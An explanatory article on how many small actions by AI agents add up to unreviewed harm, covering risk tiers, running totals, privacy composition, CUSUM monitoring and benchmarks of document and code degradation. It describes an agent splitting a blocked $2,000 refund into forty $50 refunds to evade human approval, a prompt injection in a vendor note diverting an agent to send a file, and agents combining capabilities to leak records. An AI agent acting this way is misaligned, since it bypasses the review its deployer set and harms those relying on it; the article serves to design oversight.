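# Assessing the cumulative harm of many individually minor actions by autonomous agents

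## How agents' actions are sorted by risk, and what the sorting misses

Cumulative harm is harm that several actions cause together but that none of them would cause, or cause to a serious degree, alone. Four hundred lorries a day make a village street hard to live on, though each is a nuisance for only a minute. The same kind of harm can come from AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person authorising each one. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write software, and a busy agent takes hundreds or thousands of actions a day, nearly all of them small. The deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) usually sorts these actions by risk and has people review only the risky ones. This process can miss cumulative harm because nobody reviews the combined effect of the actions.

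### Why people do not approve every action

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through one of its software tools, observes the result, and repeats. An action is one use of a tool, such as reading a file, sending an email or issuing a refund. The software around the model turns the model's output into the action and can hold it back until somebody approves it, so the single action is the natural place to put a check.

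Few deployers could have a person make that check every time. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". People who must approve everything also soon stop reading the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty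 or more prompts.

Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a dummy environment with nothing of their own at risk, so real users may do better. But the decline over a session is about what one would expect after someone has clicked "approve" fifty times.

Deployers therefore ration human review by giving each action an action tier, a risk class that determines how much review it gets. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* advises developers to rate each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Its examples of actions that should go to a person include large refunds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has three tiers: approve automatically, notify the user, and require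 approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than a hundred contributors, also ties human oversight to risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

### Four tiers

In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) sorts agents' actions into four tiers based on their stakes and reversibility. Stakes are the size of the potential harm if the agent acts in error, and reversibility is how easily the consequences can be undone. An order that the buyer can still cancel may have high stakes but be easy to reverse, while a trivial public post under the user's name is hard to take back.

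| Tier | Actions it covers | Human review | Customer-service example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Automatic | Low stakes, reversible | None at the time; a log and periodic audits | Look up an order |
| 2. Notify | Medium stakes | A notice in real time, with a right to revoke | Send a templated reply |
| 3. Approve | High stakes, or hard to reverse | A person approves before the agent acts | Issue a refund |
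| 4. Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | The agent may not act alone; several parties must authorise, or nobody can | Modify a legal agreement |

The European Union's AI Act sorts whole systems into risk categories, whereas Bahidika sorts individual actions, so one agent can move through several tiers during a single task. The deployer assigns the tiers by estimating each action's stakes and reversibility. Stakes are estimated from the money at risk, the number of outsiders affected, and exposure to regulators. Reversibility is estimated from whether an automatic rollback exists and how long it remains available. The tier also depends on context, so the same email may belong in Tier 1 when sent from a test environment and in Tier 3 when sent from an executive's account.

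In practice, much depends on the size or risk at which an action must be reviewed. Refunds are in Tier 3 by default, but in one of Bahidika's scenarios a retailer's agent may issue small refunds by itself. Suppose a support agent may refund up to $50 without review and makes 400 refunds a day. A person who spent two minutes checking each one would need more than thirteen hours a day, to prevent errors of at most $50 each. The threshold is sensible for any single refund, but it also lets the agent pay out up to $20,000 a day without review.

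### Tier laundering

Suppose a customer of that retailer asks for a $2,000 refund on a set of office chairs. The agent tries to issue it, but the payment tool rejects the request because it is over the limit. The agent is still trying to settle the complaint, so it issues forty refunds of $50, each within its permission. The customer gets the full $2,000 without the human approval that a refund of that size requires.

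Bahidika calls this tier laundering, meaning a run of low-tier actions that together amount to a higher-tier outcome. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require an intent to conceal, and the refund agent needed none to find a way around an obstacle. Tier laundering doesn't always cost money, either. If the retailer owed the $2,000, it lost only the review that would have checked whether it did. Bahidika considers tier laundering the most important gap in current tier policies and sketches an algorithm, so far untested, that raises an action's tier when recent actions add up to a higher-tier outcome.

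A lower threshold would not close the gap, because at $20 the agent needs a hundred refunds instead of forty. In *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, Stewart uses a hiring example to show how steps that each comply with a rule can break it together. The rule requires that a protected group be selected at no less than 80% of the majority's rate. A company screens CVs, then tests skills, then scores interviews, and the group passes each stage at exactly 80% of the majority's rate. Each stage complies, but over the whole process the group's relative rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, which breaks the rule.

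Refund amounts add up and selection rates multiply, but in both examples, records must contain more than a list of passed checks for anyone to judge the combined effect. To assess its forty refunds, the retailer needs to know the amounts and that one customer received them all.

### Combination, repetition and crowding

Small actions can pass review and still do harm in three ways. These ways differ in who could notice the harm, which matters more for oversight than its size.

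**The steps of one task can combine into a different act.** The forty refunds are an example, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) has another that doesn't depend on adding up amounts. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note divert the agent midway, and it then asks permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user expected the agent to send the auditor a file, and only the earlier steps show why this request should be refused.

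Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, explains the gap as a mismatch of levels, in which users authorise a task, software grants permission for single operations, and the consequences arrive as outcomes. That seems right, but it fits less well with Huang's leading example, retold from *Fortune*, of a coding agent that deleted 1,206 executive records from a database. Deleting records in bulk is a high-stakes operation in itself, and the tiers above would have stopped it. The example is better evidence that some deployers have no working tiers than that tiers miss cumulative harm.

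**Repetition.** One agent repeats a small harm for months. Suppose the refund agent misreads its instructions in one case out of twenty and pays customers who are owed nothing. It then makes twenty wrong refunds a day, which add up to as much as $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. No task contains anything suspicious. Each refund goes to a different customer, and a reviewer who read a whole conversation would find at most a $50 mistake. Only someone who added up the errors across thousands of conversations would see the total loss.

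To limit slowly accumulating harm, Bahidika proposes an action budget, a cap on the money, tool calls or time an agent may use before someone must authorise it again. The cap would force a person to look, but a budget in dollars counts right and wrong refunds alike, so that person must still find the errors. Replacing human approval with an automatic checker doesn't provide a count of errors either. Claude Code's checker hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, but permitted actions never add to either count.

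**Crowding** occurs when agents with many different owners burden the same person or resource. For example, a thousand agents, each with a different owner, might each send one code contribution to a volunteer software project. If a volunteer needs ten minutes to review each contribution, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work.

Under Bahidika's illustrative defaults, opening a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) is a Tier 2 action, meaning the agent goes ahead and notifies its user. All thousand owners can follow that rule perfectly. Each is notified of one modest contribution and can withdraw it at any time, but withdrawing it doesn't give the volunteer back the ten minutes. The tier reflects the action's stakes and reversibility for the owner, while the burden falls on someone else.

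The example of a thousand strangers' agents all submitting work to one project goes well beyond what the typical project saw in 2025. The best figures come from *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which compared pull requests at 294 widely used projects that year with a projection from the previous two years. There were about 520 more a week than projected, or about 27,000 over the year. Spread evenly, that is fewer than two extra a week per project. Regular contributors sent nearly all of the extra pull requests, and one-time contributors accounted for about 25 a week across all 294 projects. The count excludes accounts marked as bots, so it mostly covers people using AI tools, and the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025.

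But the review load is uneven across projects. Afroz and colleagues single out Kibana, a data-visualisation project where pull requests rose from an average of 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. At ten minutes each, reviewing the increase alone would take thirty hours a week. Ten minutes may also be too low. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The 239 practitioners in their own survey did not reject AI contributions outright, but wanted them to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer for the code. When these were missing, reviewers had to do extra work to compensate.

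The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests that better agents will not cure crowding. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, recount that the project closed its reward scheme for security reports in January 2026, under a flood of plausible but unfounded AI-generated ones. By October its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that the invented reports had largely disappeared. Accurate AI-assisted reports kept arriving in high volume, often hundreds of lines long. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Accurate bug reports are useful, and their senders have done nothing wrong, but in large numbers the reports can still exhaust the people who read them. Baltes and colleagues conclude that as long as a person must check any part of a contribution, total review time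 grows with the number of contributions.

Crowding is also the hardest of the three to govern. The retailer runs its agent and holds every record, so it could start adding up refunds at any time. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings like this, where one organisation governs all the agents, from shared environments with agreed rules and from open ones with no central authority. The volunteer project is close to the open end. It can set rules for what it accepts, but it has no say over how a thousand strangers configure their agents, and none of those owners can see what the others have sent.

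### Terms for adding up small harms

Environmental law is the richest precedent for this problem. For half a century, regulators have reviewed projects according to their size, letting small ones through with little or no scrutiny. This left the same gap. Developers split large projects into parts that fell below the threshold, and many small projects together did damage that nobody had assessed.

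Splitting means dividing one undertaking into parts that each escape review. American courts call it segmentation and European lawyers call it salami slicing. The forty refunds are splitting, regardless of the agent's intent. The receptor, which assessors also call a valued component, is the person, resource or system harmed. For the refund agent it is the retailer's money, and for the code contributions it is the reviewers' time. The baseline is the state of the receptor against which assessors measure change. Baltes and colleagues point out that review time was already short before AI assistants became widespread, and 167 hours are a greater burden to a project with a month's backlog than to one with time to spare.

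A running total is a continuing count of harm or exposure across actions, in one unit such as dollars or hours. The window is the period or set of actions the total covers. The ceiling is the total at which an action is stopped or sent to a person for review.

The retailer might keep a thirty-day running total of each customer's refunds and have a person review any refund that brings it to $200, such as the fourth $50 refund for the office chairs. This total would miss the twenty wrong refunds a day, because they go to twenty different customers. To catch those, the retailer would need a total across all customers and a way to tell wrong refunds from right ones. The volunteer project would count hours of review. An owner whose agent sends one contribution would record only ten minutes, so only the project could record the total of 167 hours.

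## The theory of how small harms add up

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in his 1966 article "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, the only reliable way into the town in all weathers. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), which quotes the article at length, the trains were slow and uncomfortable, so many people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line earned too little to continue and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

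Each traveller had decided only how to make one trip. Nobody had asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway, and they might well have said yes. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and their choices together produce the large decision X = 100x, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for X.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applies the idea outside economics. He observes that Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of small conversions, although nobody had planned to destroy it. The Florida Everglades declined in much the same way, as people added wells for Miami, drainage canals and roads one at a time. Odum supposes, without giving evidence, that the public would have chosen to keep the marshes. His argument doesn't really depend on this,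 because nobody responsible for the whole coast ever made the decision. He partly blames the agencies at the top, which tended to leave such decisions to lower levels by default.

The two cases differ in who bears the loss. In Ithaca, the people who made the small choices lost the train themselves. A landowner who drained a marsh could keep the gain and leave most of the loss to others on the coast. The owners of coding agents are in the landowner's position, so telling them about the total harm might not change what they do.

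Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a harder case. A thousand torturers each press a button that very slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. No victim notices any single press, but after a thousand presses they are all in severe pain. Parfit thought an act can be wrong even if its own effect is imperceptible, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Shelly Kagan later questioned whether such cases exist. He argued that if a victim goes from no pain to agony, some press must change what the victim would report, and a torturer who can't tell which press that is risks making it. On either view, finding no noticeable harm in any one of a thousand actions does not show that the thousand are acceptable.

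### Four forms of accumulation

To notice small harms, an overseer must record different things depending on how the harms build up. In the simplest case, harms are additive, meaning the total is the sum of the separate harms. The retailer's wrong refunds build up this way regardless of who receives them or in what order, so a running total in dollars captures the harm completely.

Other harms stay small until the receptor reaches a tipping point. This is usually called threshold accumulation, though the threshold here is a property of the receptor, not the size at which an action must be reviewed. Suppose the volunteers on a software project can spend 30 hours a week on review. They keep up if 29 hours of work arrive each week, but at 31 hours the backlog grows by an hour every week. The contribution that takes the total past 30 hours is no larger than the rest, so a reviewer who looks only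 at that contribution will find nothing wrong with it.

A toxicology experiment shows how easily people can misjudge total harm when it does not rise in proportion to exposure. In *Something from "Nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, and tested the mixture on yeast that responds to oestrogens. They set the proportions by potency so that no chemical could dominate, and kept each one below its no-observed-effect concentration, the highest concentration at which a test detects no effect. The mixture still had a substantial effect. With each chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the response reached up to 40% of the maximum.

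The results suggest that the chemicals acted as a combined dose and did not amplify one another. Silva and colleagues compared several ways of predicting the joint effect. Concentration addition, which treats each chemical as a weaker or stronger version of the others and adds up the doses, predicted it accurately. Adding up the separate effects gave predictions that were clearly too low.

Some invented numbers show why the two sums differ. Suppose the effect is the square of the dose. One unit of a chemical has an effect of 1, so the effects of eight such doses add up to 8. But the total dose is 8 units, which has an effect of 64, even though the chemicals have not interacted. For the volunteer project, this means adding up the hours of review first and then asking what the total would do to the reviewers, because adding up eight separate verdicts of "negligible" would give the wrong answer.

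The name "no-observed-effect concentration" can also mislead, because a chemical may still have an effect at that concentration that is too small for the test to detect. *Low-Level Exposure to Multiple Chemicals* (Kortenkamp, Faust and colleagues, 2007) criticises the assumption that a level at which a study found no adverse effect has zero effect. Similarly, a Tier 1 rating means that a deployer expects little harm from one action, not that they expect none.

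Software can treat a small risk as no risk at all. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) describes a system that decides which tools an agent may use. When the system compares plans, it adds a risk penalty of 0 for each low-risk tool, 1 for medium risk and 4 for high risk. This is reasonable for steering a single task away from dangerous tools when a safer route exists, but it would not work as a running total of harm, since ten thousand low-risk actions would score zero. The paper also acknowledges that its tiers miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

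Such combinations are the interacting form, in which the joint harm differs from what adding up doses or effects would predict. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden capability together when neither can reach it alone. The proof needs only three capabilities. One agent has A, the other has B, and having both gives access to C, which the rules forbid. For example, one agent may be able to read customer records while another can send email outside the company. Each passes its own safety check, but together they can leak the records.

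The counterexample is deliberately tiny, but it shows that checking the agents separately cannot establish that the pair is safe if the rules allow a combination like this one. Adding up their risk scores won't help either, because A and B may each deserve a score of nearly zero. The counterexample does not show how often such combinations occur.

Finally, harm can depend on the order of actions. An agent that copies a database and then deletes the original has moved it, but if it deletes the original first, it has nothing left to copy. Both logs contain the same two actions, so any total computed from them is the same. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a similar point about conversations in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, where a request for personal information may be more persuasive after a user has come to trust the assistant. A later reply can also correct an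 earlier mistake, so the total harm can fall as well as rise. Their position paper has no new data and presents its scenarios as possibilities to test. But the database example is enough to show that assessing some harms requires a record of the sequence of actions, not just a count.

### Why a limit on each action leaves the total open

Suppose a rule lets an agent do up to t of harm in any one action without review. If the agent takes n actions, the rule allows up to n × t of harm in total, because it doesn't limit the number of actions. For the refund agent, t is $50 and n is 400 a day, which gives the $20,000.

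A human clerk can handle only so many customers in a day, which limits the number of actions, n. Many rules about small payments probably rely on this unstated limit. An agent can double n overnight at little cost, so a rule that was adequate for a clerk may not be adequate for an agent.

Small chances of serious error also add up. If each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious error, and the errors are independent, a thousand actions have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Agents' errors tend not to be independent. If they cluster, a thousand actions may be more likely to produce no errors, but when errors do occur, several will occur together. The expected number is still one per thousand actions.

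Checking actions one at a time does not limit their total harm, so a deployer has to limit the total directly. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared single-action checks with a cumulative budget in a controlled study of fleets of agents that act for one customer. Each action used up part of the customer's risk limit, according to the loss that would remain after undoing whatever could be undone. When a shared trigger set off many agents at once, single-action checks let the fleet exceed the limit by a factor of up to 48, even though every check worked correctly. The cumulative budget refused any action that would take the total past the limit, and it kept every run within the limit as long as the system charged each action the right amount.

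The factor of 48 is specific to the study's set-up, and a larger fleet would presumably produce a larger factor. The condition about charging the right amount matters more, because it assumes that somebody knows how much each action should count.

### A field with a proved rule for adding up

Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for releasing statistics without exposing the people in the data, has solved this problem for privacy harms. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who pays for staff healthcare and regularly sees how many employees are receiving prenatal care. A single count identifies nobody. But if the count goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer has learned something very private about that person by comparing two counts that were each harmless on their own.

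The remedy is to add random noise to each count before releasing it. An analysis is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.01 the factor is about 1.01, so changing one person's data can make any result at most about 1% more likely.

Suppose an analyst runs many such analyses, each with its own independent noise. The factors multiply, much like the selection rates in Stewart's hiring example. Because ε is an exponent, multiplying e^0.01 by e^0.01 gives e^0.02, so the losses add up. By the basic composition theorem, k analyses with a loss of ε each have a total loss of at most kε, the same sum as n × t.

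Steinke shows that no better rule exists for the worst case. That worst case is very unlikely, however. In Steinke's example it requires every one of the k random noise values to be positive, which for ten analyses has a probability of less than one in a thousand. If the analyst accepts a tiny chance δ′ that the guarantee will fail, a much smaller total is often possible. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) gives the formula, known as advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010:

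total loss = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

An answer can make it look slightly more likely or slightly less likely that a given person is in the data. With fresh noise each time, these errors partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of the number of queries. The first term covers that part. The second covers a small average loss that does not cancel. With ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 10^-6 (one in a million), the two theorems give these totals:

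| Queries (k) | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6.3 |

Both bounds are valid, so the analyst can use whichever is smaller. For ten queries, that is the plain sum. For 10,000 queries, the advanced theorem lowers the bound from 100 to about 6.3. A loss of 6.3 is still not very private, since the probability of a result could differ by a factor of more than 500. But at a loss of 100 the guarantee is meaningless, because the factor has 44 digits.

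In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2015), Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath later found the exact bound on total privacy loss, which holds even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. In the cases plotted in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), advanced composition overstates the exact total by about 30–40%.

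A correct rule doesn't help much if the budget keeps refilling. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, took apart the software that collected data such as new words and emojis from Mac users who had opted in. The privacy loss for each item was 1 or 2, within the range researchers commonly use. But the system allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across four applications, and it renewed that allowance daily. The possible loss after thirty days was 480, and because Apple set no lifetime limit, it could keep growing for as long as the user stayed opted in. A daily spending cap on an agent has the same weakness if nobody also tracks the monthly total.

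### What most agent harms lack

Privacy accounting works because all losses are measured in the same unit and the designer of each analysis can prove a worst-case bound on its loss in advance. The designer chooses how much noise to add, and that choice fixes the bound, ε, regardless of what the data contain or what the attacker already knows. The system can therefore count each query's ε against the privacy budget before answering it.

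Refunds meet both conditions. They are measured in dollars, and the payment tool rejects any refund above $50, so the retailer can multiply the number of refunds by $50 to find the most it could lose. Emails meet neither condition. An email's harm depends on its content and who reads it, and may involve lost time, trust or confidentiality. A deployer could score emails from 1 to 10, but two emails scored 3 would not necessarily do as much harm together as one scored 6.

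Mohammadi calls conservative pricing, which accounts for how effects depend on each other, the central open problem for a deployable budget. Agents' effects vary in kind and often occur together, and whoever declares an effect may have a reason to understate it. I think the square-root saving is also unlikely to carry over, even where a good unit exists.

Errors offset one another over many actions only if they are independent and can produce gains as well as losses. A wrong refund never earns the retailer money, and an agent that misreads an instruction once may well misread it every time. Losses like these grow in proportion to the number of actions, so the deployer has to plan for their full sum.

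### Detecting a rise in small losses

A limit on total refunds applies to correct and mistaken refunds alike, so a retailer that wants to catch errors has to track the money lost to mistaken ones and notice when it rises.

Statisticians have a standard tool for this called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of deployed models as a problem of this type, and cites a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page among its foundations. The aim is to detect a change quickly without raising too many false alarms. CUSUM keeps one number, S, which starts at zero, and updates it every day:

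S = max(0, S + x − k)

Here x is the day's loss and k is now a daily allowance, not the number of queries. S rises by the difference when the loss is above the allowance and falls when the loss is below it. S never drops below zero, so a long run of low losses can't hide a later problem. When S reaches a chosen alarm level, somebody investigates.

Suppose the refund agent makes 400 refunds a day, 1% of them are wrong, and the average wrong refund is $40. The retailer loses 4 × $40 = $160 a day. Then a software update raises the error rate to 3%, and the loss rises to 12 × $40 = $480 a day. The retailer has set k at $320, halfway between the two losses, and the alarm level at $1,000.

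Before the update, each day's loss is $160 below the allowance, so S stays at zero. Afterwards S rises by $160 a day, reaching $960 on the sixth day and $1,120 on the seventh, when the alarm goes off. By then the retailer has lost $3,360, of which $2,240 is due to the update. No refund exceeded $50, so checking refunds one at a time would have found nothing.

Real losses vary from day to day, so the alarm might come a little earlier or later. With an alarm level of $400, the alarm would come on the third day, but a run of ordinary bad days would also be more likely to set it off.

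CUSUM detects daily losses above the allowance, so it can miss a large total made up of daily losses below it. A steady loss of $300 a day from the agent's first day would never raise S, though it would cost the retailer $109,500 a year. CUSUM is also slow to detect gradual deterioration. If the daily loss starts at $160 and grows by $1 a day, S stays at zero until day 161 and the alarm comes on day 205, when losses beyond the original $160 a day have passed $21,000. The retailer therefore needs a ceiling on total losses from errors as well as an alarm for rising losses.

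Money is also unusually easy to measure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead applies CUSUM to how surprising an agent's behaviour is compared with healthy runs. With such signals, it is hard to know what counts as normal. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that classic methods set the alarm level by assuming that the data follow a known or simple pattern before the change, which is impractical for the text that language models read and write.

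Alarm rules can perform poorly when the signal is weak. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed such rules on one language model and applied them unchanged to two others. CUSUM detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one model and 1 of 18 in the other. A simpler rule based on a different signal caught 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations where nothing had changed. Dollar losses should be easier to monitor than these signals, but an overseer who wants to track trust or confidentiality may have only similar signals to work with.

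The refund example also assumes that the retailer observes its losses every day, but a wrong refund looks like a right one until somebody checks it. If a person checks 40 of the 400 refunds each day, they will find a wrong one about every two and a half days before the update and slightly more than one a day after it. These counts are a much noisier signal than the full daily loss, so the retailer must either wait longer to detect the change or accept more false alarms.

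*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a way to shorten the delay in detecting rising error risk by supplementing a limited number of human labels with a second language model's judgements. The researchers gave a question-answering model increasingly difficult prompts, and its error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that used only the human labels raised the alarm at about step 530, and one that also used the second model's judgements raised it at about step 500.

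## Experiments on errors that build up in agents' work

The $50 limit keeps each of the refund agent's mistakes small, but few tools have such a limit. An agent with permission to edit a ledger can get one figure wrong or garble half the entries, and the log records one saved file in either case. When a long job ends badly, the cause may be many small errors, or a few large ones that the deployer had classed as small. Running totals help against many small errors, but a few large ones require better checks on each action. Experiments published in 2026 found signs of both kinds of failure.

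### Twenty edits to one document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits by a language model. Checking every edit by hand would have cost too much, so they chose edits that a model can undo. In one task, a model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a new session, merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is damage.

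The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, from recipes and subtitles to crystallography files. A program scores each result on how well it preserves the original meaning. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Each run chains ten round trips, or twenty edits. The three strongest models of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, finished with scores of 81%, 73% and 72%, an average loss of about 25%.

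Within individual runs, a model reproduced the document almost perfectly in some rounds and lost 10 to 30 points or more in a few others. Averaged over hundreds of runs, the scores decline smoothly. For the three strongest models, drops of at least ten points made up 81–86% of all losses. GPT 5.4 had at least one such drop in 55% of its runs and Gemini in 38%. Laban and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that models fail by "a thousand cuts". The smaller drops still added up to 6.3 points per run for GPT 5.4, but gains in other rounds cancelled about four points of its losses.

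A ten-point drop can come from more than one mistake. A model that merges a ledger handles many entries in one edit, and the score doesn't show whether the model misread one instruction or made thirty unrelated slips. The finding is that a few edits cause most of the damage, whether each contains one mistake or many. The edit is the level that matters for oversight, because a deployer assigns a tier to the edit as a whole.

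Scores after one round trip poorly predicted scores after ten. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but GPT 5 ended at 48% and Kimi at 64%. Compounding the first loss was also inaccurate. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip, and ten losses at that rate would leave 56%, but it kept 71.5%. One likely reason is that most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so some edits were repeated, and a repeated edit seems to do less new damage. When the researchers repeated a single edit for all ten round trips, GPT 5.4 kept 87%, compared with 67% when they varied the edits to the same documents.

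Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from the same team, describes the benchmark as a stress test. Commercial systems add verification steps that the experiment left out, and Python code lost less than 1% on average even without those steps. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for running code and writing files, scores fell by about six points.

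The scores are also dated. OpenAI's models improved from 15% with GPT-4o to 72% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so the models of late 2026 probably lose less than these did. Large drops may also matter less as models improve, since they made up 95% or more of the losses for the weakest models and a smaller share, though still most of the losses, for the strongest.

### Programs that agents keep extending

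Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, looked for damage that builds up more slowly, in programs that agents write and then extend. Each of their 36 problems begins with a short specification and adds to it in stages called checkpoints, 196 in all. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches by code structure, and automatic fixes. At every checkpoint the agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the tests or its earlier conversation. An agent that designed its first version only for Python therefore has to extend or rework that code to handle other languages.

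The researchers measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. A function is a named block of code, and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through it, so each extra "if" adds one. Every function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a CC of 5 and 16 lines. Each has a mass of 5 × √16 = 20, and erosion is zero. An agent then puts every new feature into one of them, until that function has a CC of 20 and 100 lines. Its mass is now 20 × √100 = 200, against 180 for the other nine together, so erosion is 200/380, or 53%. The cut-off can make the measure jump, because a function with a CC of 10 doesn't count towards erosion, but adding one more "if" makes its whole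 mass count.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. It repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, when one shared routine would have been enough. A reviewer who saw only one of those additions would have found a working feature and little to object to.

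Human programmers' code also erodes, but less. Orlanski and colleagues sampled up to 30 changes from the history of each of 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' 0.68, and erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. Per step, erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' code as in the median human project. That ratio is only a rough comparison, because an agent's step is a whole set of new features while a human's may be a one-line fix, and because the agents were building programs from nothing while many of the human projects were mature.

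Asking agents for better code helped only at the start. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but most models' code still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as without the prompt. Only GPT 5.4's code improved between start and finish. The prompt also reduced the share of checkpoints at which GPT 5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A deployer who inspects only an agent's first few changes after such an instruction would see good code and could easily conclude that the problem had gone away.

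Newer models have improved little on these results. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard that includes models from late 2026. GPT 6 Astra at its highest effort setting passes every test at 32 of 196 checkpoints (16.3%), compared with 29 for GPT 5.5, the best model in the original study. Its average erosion is 0.56, slightly worse than GPT 5.5's 0.49, and Claude Opus 5.5's is 0.70. These averages don't show whether erosion still rises as often as it did in the original study.

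It is less clear that erosion does any harm. The share of checkpoints at which agents passed the core tests fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end, but the later requirements may be harder. Showing that the inherited code caused the drop would require giving an agent the same task on better code.

### The same task on two versions of the code

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, consists of 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the code that human developers had written by that point and once from the code it produced itself in the earlier tasks. The researchers ran five coding systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

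Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code than on the developers' code. This is unlikely to be chance, because on the first task, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction. The loss was also larger on the third task (7.2 points) than on the second (4.0). When Pan and colleagues also required all tests from earlier tasks to pass, success fell from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6% on the agents' own, a gap of 14.0 points.

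Most of that gap comes from old failures that nobody repaired. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed some earlier test before the new task began, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing. The agents couldn't see the tests, and nobody had asked them to fix earlier work. Part of the 14-point gap is therefore the same failures counted again at each later task. But the old failures also hindered new work, which agents completed 7.6 points less often in these cases. One agent had to make a program accept text as well as files, and its method dropped the line endings. In the next task, it copied the faulty method into a second place and failed again.

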